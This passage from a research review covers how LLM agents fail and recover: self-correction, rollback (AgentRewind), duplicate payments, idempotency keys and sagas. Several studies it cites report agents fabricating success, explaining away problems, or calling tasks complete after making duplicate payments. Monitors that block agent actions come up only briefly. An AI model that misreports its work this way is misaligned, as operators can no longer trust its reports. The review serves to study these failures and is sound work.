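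Only 18% of agents stopped soon after a run became unrecoverable. Another 24% kept repairing the wrong problem and accounted for 39% of all wasted steps.

### How the task affects recovery

The studies differ on whether agents recover from mistakes, probably in large part because their tasks provide different feedback. Rahman and colleagues compared software repair with command-line tasks, using runs in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. In software repair, judging by their reasoning, agents overlooked the mistake 76% of the time, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. On the command-line tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks.

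Rahman and colleagues attribute this to tests. In software repair, a failing test reveals a mistake that the agent overlooked, and a passing one confirms the fix. Many command-line tasks provide no such feedback. The two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty and in the models that attempted them, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to feedback.

The questions in Who&When give even less sign of an error, because no program crashes when an agent invents an opening time or a distance. This may be why fabrication was the original fault in 26% of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, while in programming it usually comes late. Zhao and colleagues also found fabricated success in 26% of failed programming runs, but 84% of it began at or after the point of no return. Someone who finds a false report of success in a programming run should probably look for an earlier mistake,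 but in a research task the false report may be the original mistake.

### Answers that no agent wrote

Wang and colleagues noticed that many of the Magentic-One runs crashed when the orchestrator called its model to update a record of the team's progress and the model provider's content filter rejected the call. The harness then usually printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

A text search of all 184 raw logs found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs and none of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. The harness printed an answer in 25 of the 26. The dataset's human annotators attributed four of these 25 failures to the orchestrator and the other 21 to another agent, mostly the web surfer.

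The labels may still identify real mistakes, since the web surfer could have gone wrong long before the crash. But nobody can tell whether the team would have corrected the mistake if the run had continued. A researcher who uses these labels to test a method of assigning blame would mark the method correct for blaming the web surfer, even though the filter ended the run.

The crashes also affect Wang and colleagues' results. The harness supplied the final answer in more than half of the Magentic-One runs they annotated, so the measured distance between fault and failure depends partly on when the filter was triggered.

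Other studies may miss such failures because they exclude the runs in which they occur. Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs and excluded 1,197 that crashed or never finished, mostly because of infrastructure or harness problems. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how agents behave, but a company that relies on an agent has to deal with those failures too.

### What a failure label leaves out

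*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a set of 14 failure categories in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of results. The categories include repeating a step, stopping too early and verifying something incorrectly. Researchers can use these labels to count the symptoms of failure in a common vocabulary.

The same symptom can have many causes. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 runs. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 of them, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handoff in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. To prevent the failure, in some runs the verifier would have had to check the source of a claim, and in others it would have had to check whether the team was working on the right task. Claude assigned the MAST labels and identified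 the original faults, so inconsistent labeling could account for some of this variety.

MAST also has no category for a harness that invents an answer, or for damage to an outside system. Cemri and colleagues developed it from teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams whose agents keep their information private and adds failures that MAST lacks, such as "undiscovered capability". Some MAST failures, such as the loss of a shared conversation history, don't arise in those teams.

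### Controls judged on paper

For each of the 95 runs, Claude also judged which controls would have detected the error and been able to act on it. A run can count toward several controls, but only one is the most direct:

| Control | Runs within reach | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads unused evidence | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Goal, limits and acceptance criteria fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
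| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule for ending stalled runs | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Provenance for every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Policy that checks each action | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Enforced rules for coordination between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Separating instructions from untrusted data | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Checkpoint and rollback | 1 (1%) | 0 |

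Provenance was most often the direct control because a harness that stores only facts that have a source would block many fabrications.

Wang and colleagues did not rerun any agent with these controls, so the table shows what each control might achieve under favorable conditions. The figure for an independent judge is especially optimistic because it assumes that the judge would recognize the evidence the agents overlooked. The observer that Zhao and colleagues tested caught at most 29% of lost runs. It had a different task and different runs, but its result is a reason to test a judge before relying on it.

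The ranking also reflects the kind of work in the sample. The agents answered questions and wrote programs in sandboxes, and in 92 runs they didn't touch any shared or outside system. Controls on actions would probably matter more where agents can send payments or, as in the run with the renamed account, change a company's user directory.

Checkpoints rank last partly because a saved state can't detect an error. Claude separately judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have started again with the same fault. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to state the agents shared.

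## How can an agent correct its course without repeating the mistake?

When the agents in Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs responded to evidence of an error, they usually retried the action or made a new plan, and at least part of the false belief survived. To correct an error fully, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the false belief behind it, remove that belief and everything derived from it, and resume the task from a sound state.

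### A new action from an old belief

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes an agent that had to cap an account's spending at the equivalent of 20,000 RMB. A tool converted the amount to $2,857.14, but the agent set the cap at 20,000. It then reviewed its previous step, found that the cap should have been in dollars, and changed it to 2,857.14.

Suppose instead that the agent believed the account was in RMB, and that the bank rejected the cap because no cap may exceed 10,000. The agent might then set two caps of 10,000, one for each of the client's cards. The bank accepts both, and the client's staff can now spend seven times the intended amount. The agent has changed its action, but it still believes the account is in RMB and will make the same mistake with the next cap. If it has also noted that a $5,000 order fits the budget, correcting the caps won't correct that note.

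Real runs show a similar pattern. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of desktop and web tasks. Agents resolved 725 of these errors (52%) without help. In 200 of 613 pairs of errors where the agent had recovered from the first before making the second, both were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice.

When both errors in a pair were of the same type, agents recovered from 76% of the later errors, compared with 48% in the other pairs. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents learn from having fixed a similar error. But an agent that repeats a type of error may have fixed only the first instance and not its cause. Some types of error are also easier to fix than others, which would produce the same difference without any learning.

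Agents that recovered from only some of their errors completed the task about as often as those that recovered from none. The completion rate was 60% in runs where agents recovered from every error, 18% where they recovered from some, and 21% where they recovered from none. A run with partial recovery contains at least two errors, so its task may have been harder.

### Self-review

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois tested whether language models could improve their answers to reasoning problems just by reconsidering them. They found that the models struggled to do so without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse.

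Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) later qualified this result in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They planted errors in the reasoning of open models and found that the models, even those without special training in long reasoning, often corrected the errors before finishing the answer.

More accurate models are not necessarily better at correcting themselves. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5, the weakest, answered 66% of problems correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors. The strongest answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7% of its errors. One proposed explanation is that a strong model's remaining errors lie deeper in its reasoning. Those errors may also just come from the hardest problems, where any model would struggle to correct itself.

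Agents on long tasks have the same weakness. In the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, agents solved the task after a first mistake in 30.5% of cases, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake. The researchers call these figures directional because they come from smaller samples than their other results.

Agents also seem to recognize other agents' errors more easily than their own. Li and Cai cite this as a finding of ReflecTool-Bench, a 2026 test of tool use, and *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls a weakness of this kind the "self-correction blind spot". This is probably because an agent's context contains the reasoning that led to the mistake, which makes the mistake look justified. If so, the same model might do better as a reviewer that sees only the task and the result.

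### A second model, a test or a fresh observation

A separate reviewer isn't committed to the agent's reasoning, but it still makes mistakes. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to identify the failures among 600 software-repair runs, about half of which had failed. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, but 39% of the runs it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%, and about a third of its flags were wrong.

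A test gives the agent evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of its reasoning. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) had ten models extend a growing Python program, with unit tests after each addition and one chance to fix any failure. GPT-5 completed the longest chains of tasks and recovered from failures most often. Some smaller models completed shorter chains but were also good at recovering, so the ability to complete long chains is only partly related to the ability to recover.

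Tests work best where someone can state in advance what a correct result looks like. In the spending example, a test might check only that the bank accepted the cap, and both wrong caps would pass.

Error messages from tools are another source of evidence, but they often include a suggested fix, which may be wrong for an agent. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tests messages from tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. When a message included an incorrect terminal command as a fix, removing the command and keeping only the cause of the error raised the recovery rate by an average of 37.5 percentage points.

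Agents sometimes still need to be told the correct remedy. When the message told them only that they lacked permission or had reached a usage limit, they gave up without a repair in at least 89% of trials. For missing permissions, the recovery rate was 53% when the message named the login tool and 28% when it vaguely asked the agent to reauthorize.

An agent can also look at the environment again, which is often the only check available when there are no tests. In the renamed-account run, looking at the user directory would have exposed the false belief. The weakness of this check is that the agent has to interpret what it sees.

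### Finding the cause

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents controlling a simulated robot arm can correct their course after a mistake. Each of the 40 tasks contains a hidden obstacle that makes the obvious approach fail. In one task, a key won't turn clockwise, and the agent has to infer from the stalled movement that it should turn the key the other way. Repeating the first action never works. The agent isn't told whether it succeeded until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps.

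GPT-6 Astra succeeded on its first attempt in 50% of trials and Claude Opus 5.5 in 47.5%. In 87% of Astra's first-attempt successes and 68% of Opus's, the agent had made an error and repaired it. This is much better than the older results on self-correction would suggest, although these agents could see the physical effects of their actions.

When Xie and colleagues told these two agents the hidden cause, most of the agents' remaining errors disappeared. The two agents therefore struggled mainly with diagnosis, whereas weaker agents also had trouble carrying out the right action. When the sign of trouble was subtle, agents often noticed it, explained it away and reported success. They also seldom restored all the earlier steps that a later action had undone.

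A model diagnosing a failure can go wrong in detecting it, locating it or explaining it, and *BenchTrace* (2026) tests each of these separately. A model that blames a harmless part of the run may draw the wrong lesson and do worse afterward. The right place to resume may be well before the step where the error became visible. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) uses a separate model to look for that place.

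An agent can diagnose an error correctly and still make a poor new plan. On *ParaRecover* (2026), a test of agents that call several tools at once, models were fairly good at locating errors but worse at revising their plans precisely. Over 89% of the revised plans eventually completed the task, but they wasted many calls.

An agent can compare several possible repairs before committing to one. *RESKILL* (2026) does this with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a text game about crafting recipes. The model solved 9.9% of the tasks at first and 21.9% after one round of repair, compared with about 14% when it committed to a single repair. Simulating each option before acting can also help, as it did in the experiment on following links through a network of facts. But simulation is reliable only if the agent can predict what its actions will do, and an agent with a false belief will use that belief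 in its predictions.

*FAMA* (2026) also provides evidence for specific diagnosis. On simulated customer-service tasks, open models did better when given an analysis of their particular failures than when given a general instruction to reflect and revise.

### What to delete and what to keep

Once the agent has found the false belief, the text that contains it may still be in the context window. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, measured how hard it is to neutralize such text. In the experiment, a user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a factual question and then gave up. Shnaidman tested seven open models on two sets of questions, making 14 combinations, and counted how many returned to the behavior they had shown without the pressure:

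| Repair | Combinations restored |
|---|---|
| User's retraction, instruction to ignore it, or self-check | 2–3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary of the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| Conversation rebuilt from the facts of the task | 12 of 14 |
| Deletion of the false passage | 14 of 14 |

Deleting some of the user's messages helped, but in a follow-up on five combinations, the models returned to normal only when all of those messages were deleted. Leaving the false passage in place and adding reliable evidence also helped, raising accuracy from 37% to 93%. These were older models with at most 14 billion parameters, answering questions in a conversation. Current agents may respond better to a retraction.

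For an agent, however, deletion can also remove useful evidence. In the robot experiment, agents that kept the history of a failed attempt did better on the next one than agents that started afresh. One agent running on GPT-6 Astra failed to pick up a thin card from above. After a reset, it used what it had learned and slid the card to the edge of a board, then gripped the part that stuck out. Without the history, an agent might have tried from above again.

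These results are compatible if the two histories contain different information. The user's insistence contained nothing true, while the failed attempt showed that one approach didn't work. A good repair should therefore remove the false conclusion and what followed from it but keep the observations that exposed it. *AgentRewind* (2026) does something close to this by cutting the context back to an earlier step, restoring the files to their state at that step, and adding one message recording what the agent learned from the abandoned attempt.

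The agent's context also has to match the outside world. In their grid tasks, Pakhomov and colleagues showed that it is harmful to erase a mistake from the history but leave it on the grid.

Restarting from notes follows the same principle, provided the notes have been checked. An agent that restarts with the false note "the account is in RMB" has a shorter context but keeps the error. If each note records its source, the harness can find and discard the notes that depend on a false one, such as the $5,000 order in the spending example. Chen and colleagues describe another approach, which divides a task into subgoals with separate contexts so that a mistake in one is less likely to affect unrelated decisions.

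### When to wait and when to stop

Agents often correct themselves, so an operator who intervenes immediately may interrupt a recovery. In the study by Duan and colleagues, the median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though a few took far longer, up to 78. Newer models also recovered more often. On the same desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 44%.

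A reasonable rule might be to give the agent a few more steps, then intervene if the error is still there. Duan and colleagues also trained a predictor, ReCoF, to estimate at the moment of an error whether the agent will recover. It identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agents never resolved, depending on the model. The researchers haven't tested whether intervening based on these predictions improves results. Waiting is a bad idea if the next step could cause irreversible damage.

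Loops are easier to recognize. Li and Cai's training method treats a run as looping if its last few actions and their results exactly match an earlier part of the run, ignoring irrelevant differences such as timestamps. A harness could apply the same test while an agent works. This would probably have caught the agent that reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex Turner.

Exact matching misses loops in which the agent rewords its request each time, and it can stop an agent that is sensibly checking on a slow process. A harness therefore also needs a limit on how long the agent may go without progress, and the right limit depends on the task. Ending a loop saves time and money but doesn't correct the mistake that caused it, so an agent restarted with the same notes will probably enter the same loop.

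### Training for recovery

ReflectPO, a method Li and Cai published in October 2026, trains a model to notice and correct its own errors. They first measured how often Qwen3-8B did this without special training. It made at least one error in 84% of its runs on two tests of tool use, and it later corrected 19% of the wrong steps. It corrected all of its errors in only 14% of the runs that had any.

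The method compares several runs of the same task that begin identically and then diverge. When one branch ends much worse than another, a stronger model reads both and writes a hint about what to reconsider. The harness then restores the environment to a point on the failed branch, inserts the hint and lets the agent continue. The method also creates similar hints when an agent gets stuck in a loop.

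Training makes the actions in the continued run more likely if that run ends with a higher reward than the original, and less likely if it ends with a lower one. The text used for this update leaves out the hint, so the model has to learn to recover without it.

ReflectPO raised Qwen3-8B's average score on the two tests from 39.6 to 45.4, while Reinforce++, a standard form of reinforcement learning, raised it to 41.3. ReflectPO's effect on recovery was small. It increased the share of corrected steps by 2.5 percentage points more than Reinforce++, which left that share almost unchanged. The model trained with ReflectPO still failed to correct roughly four out of five wrong steps, and much of its higher score probably comes from making fewer errors. Larger models might benefit more, since a version with half as many parameters gained only 3.4 points.

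A simpler method adds artificial mistakes to examples of good work. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) inserts a wrong tool call into an expert's run, followed by the expert's original next action and a remark that the call failed. Since the correct action is the same as it would have been without the mistake, this teaches the model to carry on after a harmless error, but not to repair damage.

### Voting on a million steps

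Another approach is to prevent mistakes from entering the run by requesting each decision several times. At each of its 1,048,575 steps, MAKER, the system that completed the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, kept requesting answers until one had *k* more votes than any other.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* derives how well this works. Suppose that each vote is correct with probability *p*, that votes are independent, and that there is only one rival answer. The correct answer then wins a step with probability

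*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

The chance of completing all *s* steps without a mistake is this probability raised to the power *s*, which is the same as

(1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With *p* = 0.99, the formulas give these results for the 20-disk puzzle:

| Required lead *k* | Wrong decisions | Average votes per step | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | practically 0% |
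| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

Raising the required lead, *k*, from three votes to four adds about one vote per step but makes a mistake roughly a hundred times less likely. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step. The actual run used GPT-4.1 mini, which made about one mistake per thousand answers of normal length, and a lead of three was enough.

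The calculation holds only if the votes are independent. If the model answers a particular step correctly only 40% of the time, and all its wrong answers agree, the right answer wins 23% of the time with *k* = 3 and 16% with *k* = 4, so more votes make the wrong decision more likely.

Some shared errors occurred in the Towers of Hanoi. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, and some steps produced two wrong answers in a row far more often than chance would predict. MAKER reduced these errors by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

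Most work is also harder to divide into steps that a short prompt can describe, and harder to vote on. MAKER could count votes because two correct answers were identical, but two good paragraphs of a legal brief almost never are. If each vote covers several decisions, two answers are less likely to match and the expected cost rises exponentially. The researchers report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a version that also votes on how to divide up the task.

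Voting also can't correct an error that all the voters share. If every copy of the model works from notes that wrongly list the account as being in RMB, they will all vote for a cap of 20,000.

### When correction does harm

A correction can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict during a run whether an agent would fail. It scored 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the context.

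On questions that require combining several facts, these interventions never raised an agent's average success rate. Undoing actions lowered the average for an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. The harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already about to succeed. One unnecessary interruption could make the agent abandon a correct answer and start searching, which triggered further interventions up to the limit of three.

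The effect depends on three numbers. Let *f* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

*f* · *r* − (1 − *f*) · *d*

Intervention helps only if the agent's failure rate, *f*, is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*). In a pilot test on simulated household tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so the break-even point was 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, and intervention helped slightly. For MiniMax-M2.1, *d* was 7.3 times *r*, so the break-even point was 88%, but the agent failed on only 36% of the questions, too few for intervention to help.

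Better predictions would help only modestly. If the harness had intervened only in runs that were certain to fail, success would have risen by four to eight percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring *r* and *d* on 50 to 100 tasks before using such a system, and never intervening in the first two steps. All three agents in their study used models that are now well behind the best, and a stronger agent might be better at ignoring a mistaken warning.

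More informative feedback has mixed effects. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a monitor blocks tool calls that appear to contain invented details. When agents got only a generic notice, they got stuck in confused retries, and 9.4% of the blocks were false. When the monitor named the suspicious detail, false blocks fell to 2.9%. But when Vasudev and colleagues replaced their generic warning with an explanation, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 37% to 25%.

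Agents can do similar damage without outside warning. For example, programming agents can spoil a nearly correct fix by trying to improve it. One safeguard is to keep the last version that passed the tests and replace it only with another that passes.

Letting several runs finish and choosing the best can be safer than intervening during a run. In the question-answering test, a perfect judge choosing between two finished runs would have raised success by about seven to 11 points. For every model, this was more than perfectly timed intervention would have added. Real judges are imperfect but can still help. Rahman and colleagues trained a small one, Scout, on human labels of correct and incorrect steps. When Scout chose among five runs on command-line tasks, the chosen run succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single run. The gain was about two points on software repair and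 three on biological data analysis, a field Scout wasn't trained on.

Running a task several times and keeping the best result multiplies the computing cost, and it works only if the rejected runs have no lasting effects. An agent can write five versions of a program and discard four, but it can't do the same with payments to a supplier.

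## Which actions can be undone, and how?

If an agent mistakenly edits a file under version control, which keeps every saved version, the harness can restore the old file exactly. A payment is harder to take back. The supplier can return the money, but the refund is a second transaction, and both stay in the accounts, perhaps with a fee. Engineers call this kind of offsetting action compensation. Neither remedy works for a disclosed secret. If an agent emails a password to an outsider, the company can change the password, but it can't undo whatever the outsider has already done with it.

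Whether an action is reversible also depends on the systems around it. A deleted database can be restored if a recent backup exists somewhere the agent can't reach. A reversible action can also become irreversible later. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet is easy to correct until a colleague quotes it in an offer to a client. *DART* (2026), a rollback method for agents, therefore does not return to an earlier state if finished work elsewhere has already used the result, or if an irreversible effect that its policy protects blocks the rollback.

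### What a checkpoint must contain

A checkpoint is a saved state of a run, and rollback returns the run to that state. A complete checkpoint contains the agent's context, the files and databases it works on, the running programs, and a list of requests the agent has sent that are still unanswered.

Restoring only some of these creates new errors. If the harness restores the context but not the files, the context no longer shows a database change that is still in place. If it restores the files but not the context, the agent relies on a repair that no longer exists. A server that keeps running through the rollback may still hold the discarded data in memory. If the harness loses its record of a pending order, the agent may place the order again. Even a complete restore doesn't help if the fault is in a plan that the agent will carry out again.

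*AgentRewind*, a method from August 2026, returns the context and the files together to an earlier point and adds the agent's note on the abandoned attempt. It saves a copy of the working folder after every call to the model or a tool. An agent that judges itself stuck can request a list of earlier points and choose one. The harness then rebuilds the run up to that point from its log, without calling the model or running any tool again, so the steps it keeps don't take effect twice.

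It cannot undo network requests or affect outside services and programs running elsewhere. If the agent made a payment during the abandoned attempt, the payment still stands, but the agent will know about it only if it recorded the payment in the note.

### MettleBench

The same researchers built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks with 640 acceptance criteria in total, to test the method. Each task has 5 to 12 criteria, which the agent can't see. When the agent submits its work, a program checks the criteria in order and describes the first one the work doesn't meet. A run fails if five submissions in a row stop at the same criterion.

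Many of the tasks include ordinary operations that destroy information. In one, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a project's entire version history and also recover colleagues' lost work. The lost work survives only in saved versions that no branch points to, and removing the passwords requires purging such versions. An agent that removes the passwords before recovering the work deletes that work permanently, even though the project is under version control.

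The researchers compared four strategies, with three runs of every task. These are the average shares of tasks completed:

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a monitor that blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The monitor's poor result with GPT-5.4 is weak evidence about better monitors, because this one was a small model and the harness also blocked an action whenever the monitor's reply was unreadable. AgentRewind's advantage over starting again was not statistically significant for GPT-5.4 mini.

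One task with GPT-5.4 mini shows how the strategies differ. The agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and catalog a set of files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. A wrong setting made the catalog program overwrite those six with valid images. The agent that continued made new malformed files, but they differed from the originals. The agent that started again got the originals back but lost its finished repairs, and none of its 26 further attempts met every criterion. The agent with AgentRewind returned to just before the catalog step, which restored the files and kept the repairs, and then used the right setting.

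A partial rollback can be worse than none. GPT-5.4's success rate was 87.8% with the full version of AgentRewind and 62.2% with no rollback. The rate was 65.9% when AgentRewind did not restore the context, 51.2% when it left out the note, and 43.9% when it did not restore the files.

The researchers also took 50 runs in which the agent had got stuck and resumed each one twice from the same state. With AgentRewind, 30% of the runs succeeded, compared with 8% without it. But the gain depends on the task. On another set of engineering tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind completed 83.1%, only about four percentage points more than an agent that simply continued. In MettleBench, the agent also gets feedback every time its work falls short, which few employers can provide. The runs had no limit on tokens or time, so the results don't show whether rewinding is worth the resources it uses.

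### Paying an invoice twice

Suppose an agent has to pay a $2,400 invoice. The harness saves a checkpoint, the agent sends the payment, and the bank executes it. The harness crashes before recording the bank's response. A new harness restores the checkpoint, in which the invoice is unpaid, and the agent pays it again. The agent reasoned correctly from the state it was given, but that state omitted the first payment. A system can restore its own state but can't take back what it has already sent, which specialists in fault tolerance call the output commit problem.

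Ordinary software avoids repeating a payment after a crash by using an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiver recognize duplicates. The program creates a label, saves it, and sends it with the payment. The bank stores the label with the result. After a crash, the program reads the saved label and sends the identical request again, and the bank returns the first result without moving any money.

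The method works only if the second request carries the same label as the first, and a restored agent may change the label. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that the model writes the request anew and may word it slightly differently or invent a new reference number, in which case the bank treats it as a new payment. Even a model set to choose the most likely token each time can produce different text because of hardware rounding. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed a tool call would take effect exactly once.

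A harness can compute the key from the request so the model doesn't have to reproduce it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) derives it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and the approximate time. However, if a retry changes the description from "Invoice 1041" to "Payment of invoice 1041", the keys differ and the bank pays twice.

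*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) identifies repeated calls by a key built from only selected fields, which for a payment could be the supplier and the invoice number. A retry with different wording still matches, but if the customer pays the invoice in two installments on the same day, the tool will treat the second as a duplicate and return the result of the first. By default the tool stores keys for 24 hours, so it wouldn't match a retry on Monday to a payment sent on Friday.

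### Why checking first isn't always enough

A careful agent would ask the bank whether the payment has already gone through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well this works in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models, in which requests to services such as billing, email and software deployment went wrong in various ways. When the service had completed the action and only its response was lost, the six strongest models checked whether the action had been done and duplicated it in only 0.5% of episodes.

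But when the request was still on its way as the agent checked, the same six models produced duplicates in 56% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra did so in 25% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%, because the agent received an ordinary confirmation and had no reason to check.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of slow requests. Suppose a payment request times out. Either it was lost, or the bank will execute it ten minutes from now. Until then, every check shows no payment in both cases. To guarantee that the invoice gets paid if the request was lost, an agent must eventually resend it. If it resends within the ten minutes and the request was only slow, it pays twice. The agent can avoid this by waiting, but only if it knows the longest time a request can take.

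Waiting can also be slow. When every slow request took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of episodes right. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited an hour got only 84% right, and the average episode took 50 minutes. A harness that attached keys to every request reached 94% in a minute and a half.

Agents were less careful when they could look up their past actions. They produced duplicates in about 30% of those episodes. When the service offered no way to check, they usually asked a human operator and produced duplicates in 13% of episodes.

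In a version of the test where every service accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of episodes. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a slow request led to a duplicate. In two cases the agent changed the key, for instance by adding "-retry1", and each time the service carried out the action twice.

### A safer retry

These results suggest a procedure in which the model decides what to pay and the harness keeps track of the payment:

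1. Before anything leaves the system, the harness writes the intention to a durable log: the invoice, the amount, the recipient and a key that the harness has generated.
2. It sends exactly this request, replacing any key that the model has supplied.
3. It records the bank's answer.

After a crash, the new harness reads the log before the model acts. If the log contains an answer, the harness gives it to the model and sends nothing to the bank. If the log contains an intention without an answer, the harness queries the bank about the request with that key. If the bank has no record of it, the harness sends the stored request again. This is safe even if the original is still on its way, since the bank will execute only one of the two. Where the bank doesn't accept keys, the harness must wait out any known time limit or ask a person.

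The harness must also detect when a reworded request is for the same payment. Zheng and colleagues propose that a second language model compare the request with the log. If only incidental details such as a reference number have changed, the harness returns the recorded result. If the amount or recipient has changed, it stops the request until someone confirms that the change is deliberate. They had not yet built the system, and the second model could make mistakes.

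In Li's experiment, a simpler harness that automatically repeated every failed request lowered the share of episodes with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%, because the duplicates occurred before the model had seen any error. The final report seldom reveals the problem, since the agent described the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

### Sagas

Keys prevent duplicates, but they don't help when a job fails halfway. An agent may book a flight and a hotel and then find that no car is available. Databases usually handle such cases with transactions, which take effect as a whole or not at all. Transactions are impractical when the steps take hours or are run by different companies, because nobody else could use the affected records until the transaction ended.

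In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga as an alternative. It divides the job into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on, each of which takes effect immediately and has a compensating step, *C*₁, *C*₂, *C*₃, prepared in advance. If *T*₃ fails, the system runs *C*₂ and then *C*₁, which in the travel example means canceling the hotel and then the flight. It works backward because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Even then, the traveler may still owe cancellation fees, and another customer may have missed the seat while it was booked. A step that has no compensation, such as telling the client that the trip is confirmed, belongs at the end, where no later step can fail.

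An agent often chooses its steps as it goes, so a programmer can't write the whole saga in advance. *SagaLLM* (2025) has a language model plan the job beforehand, including the compensating steps. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) instead let the agent choose freely, while software logs each tool call before it runs. If a call fails, the software retries it or looks for an alternative. If that fails too, the software works backward through the log, cancels the agent's actions, and tells the agent which ones it canceled. A tool's developer can name the tool that undoes it in its description, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Otherwise a language model has to find it.

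In one of their tests, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC handled this correctly in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and ordinary agents in none. With GPT-5.4, all of them failed every time. In another test, some machines in a factory schedule had broken down permanently. Without a spending limit, SagaLLM made ten new plans, used 5 million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's released code, so the original might have done better. Three runs per task are also too few to rank the systems.

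A more serious weakness is that RAC treats an action as having no lasting effect if it finds no compensating tool for it. A sent email would therefore count as harmless, although it is among the actions that most need attention. Retrying after a timeout could also book a second flight, unless the airline accepts idempotency keys.

### Previews, approvals and delays

When an action can be neither reversed nor compensated, safeguards have to be applied before it happens. In a staging area, the agent works on a copy, and its changes reach the live system only after they pass a test or a person approves them. In a dry run, the tool reports what it would do without doing it. *Agent-First Tool API* makes such a preview a separate phase before a tool creates or changes a record. A preview can show that a command would delete 1,200 records instead of 12, but not whether the 12 are the right ones.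 The data may also change between the preview and the action.

Approval by a person takes time. The simulated operator in Li's experiment takes 15 minutes to answer. At that rate, if an agent takes 5,000 steps and 1% of them need approval, it will spend 12.5 hours waiting. Asking only about irreversible actions shortens the delay, as does grouping several requests into one decision. Once the person approves a request, the harness should send exactly that request, because a model that rewrites it may change it.

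A delay can also make an irreversible action reversible. A mail program can hold each message for ten minutes, and a storage service can hide deleted data for two days before erasing it. The agent can keep working in the meantime, but messages arrive later and deleted data takes up storage for longer.

### The Replit database

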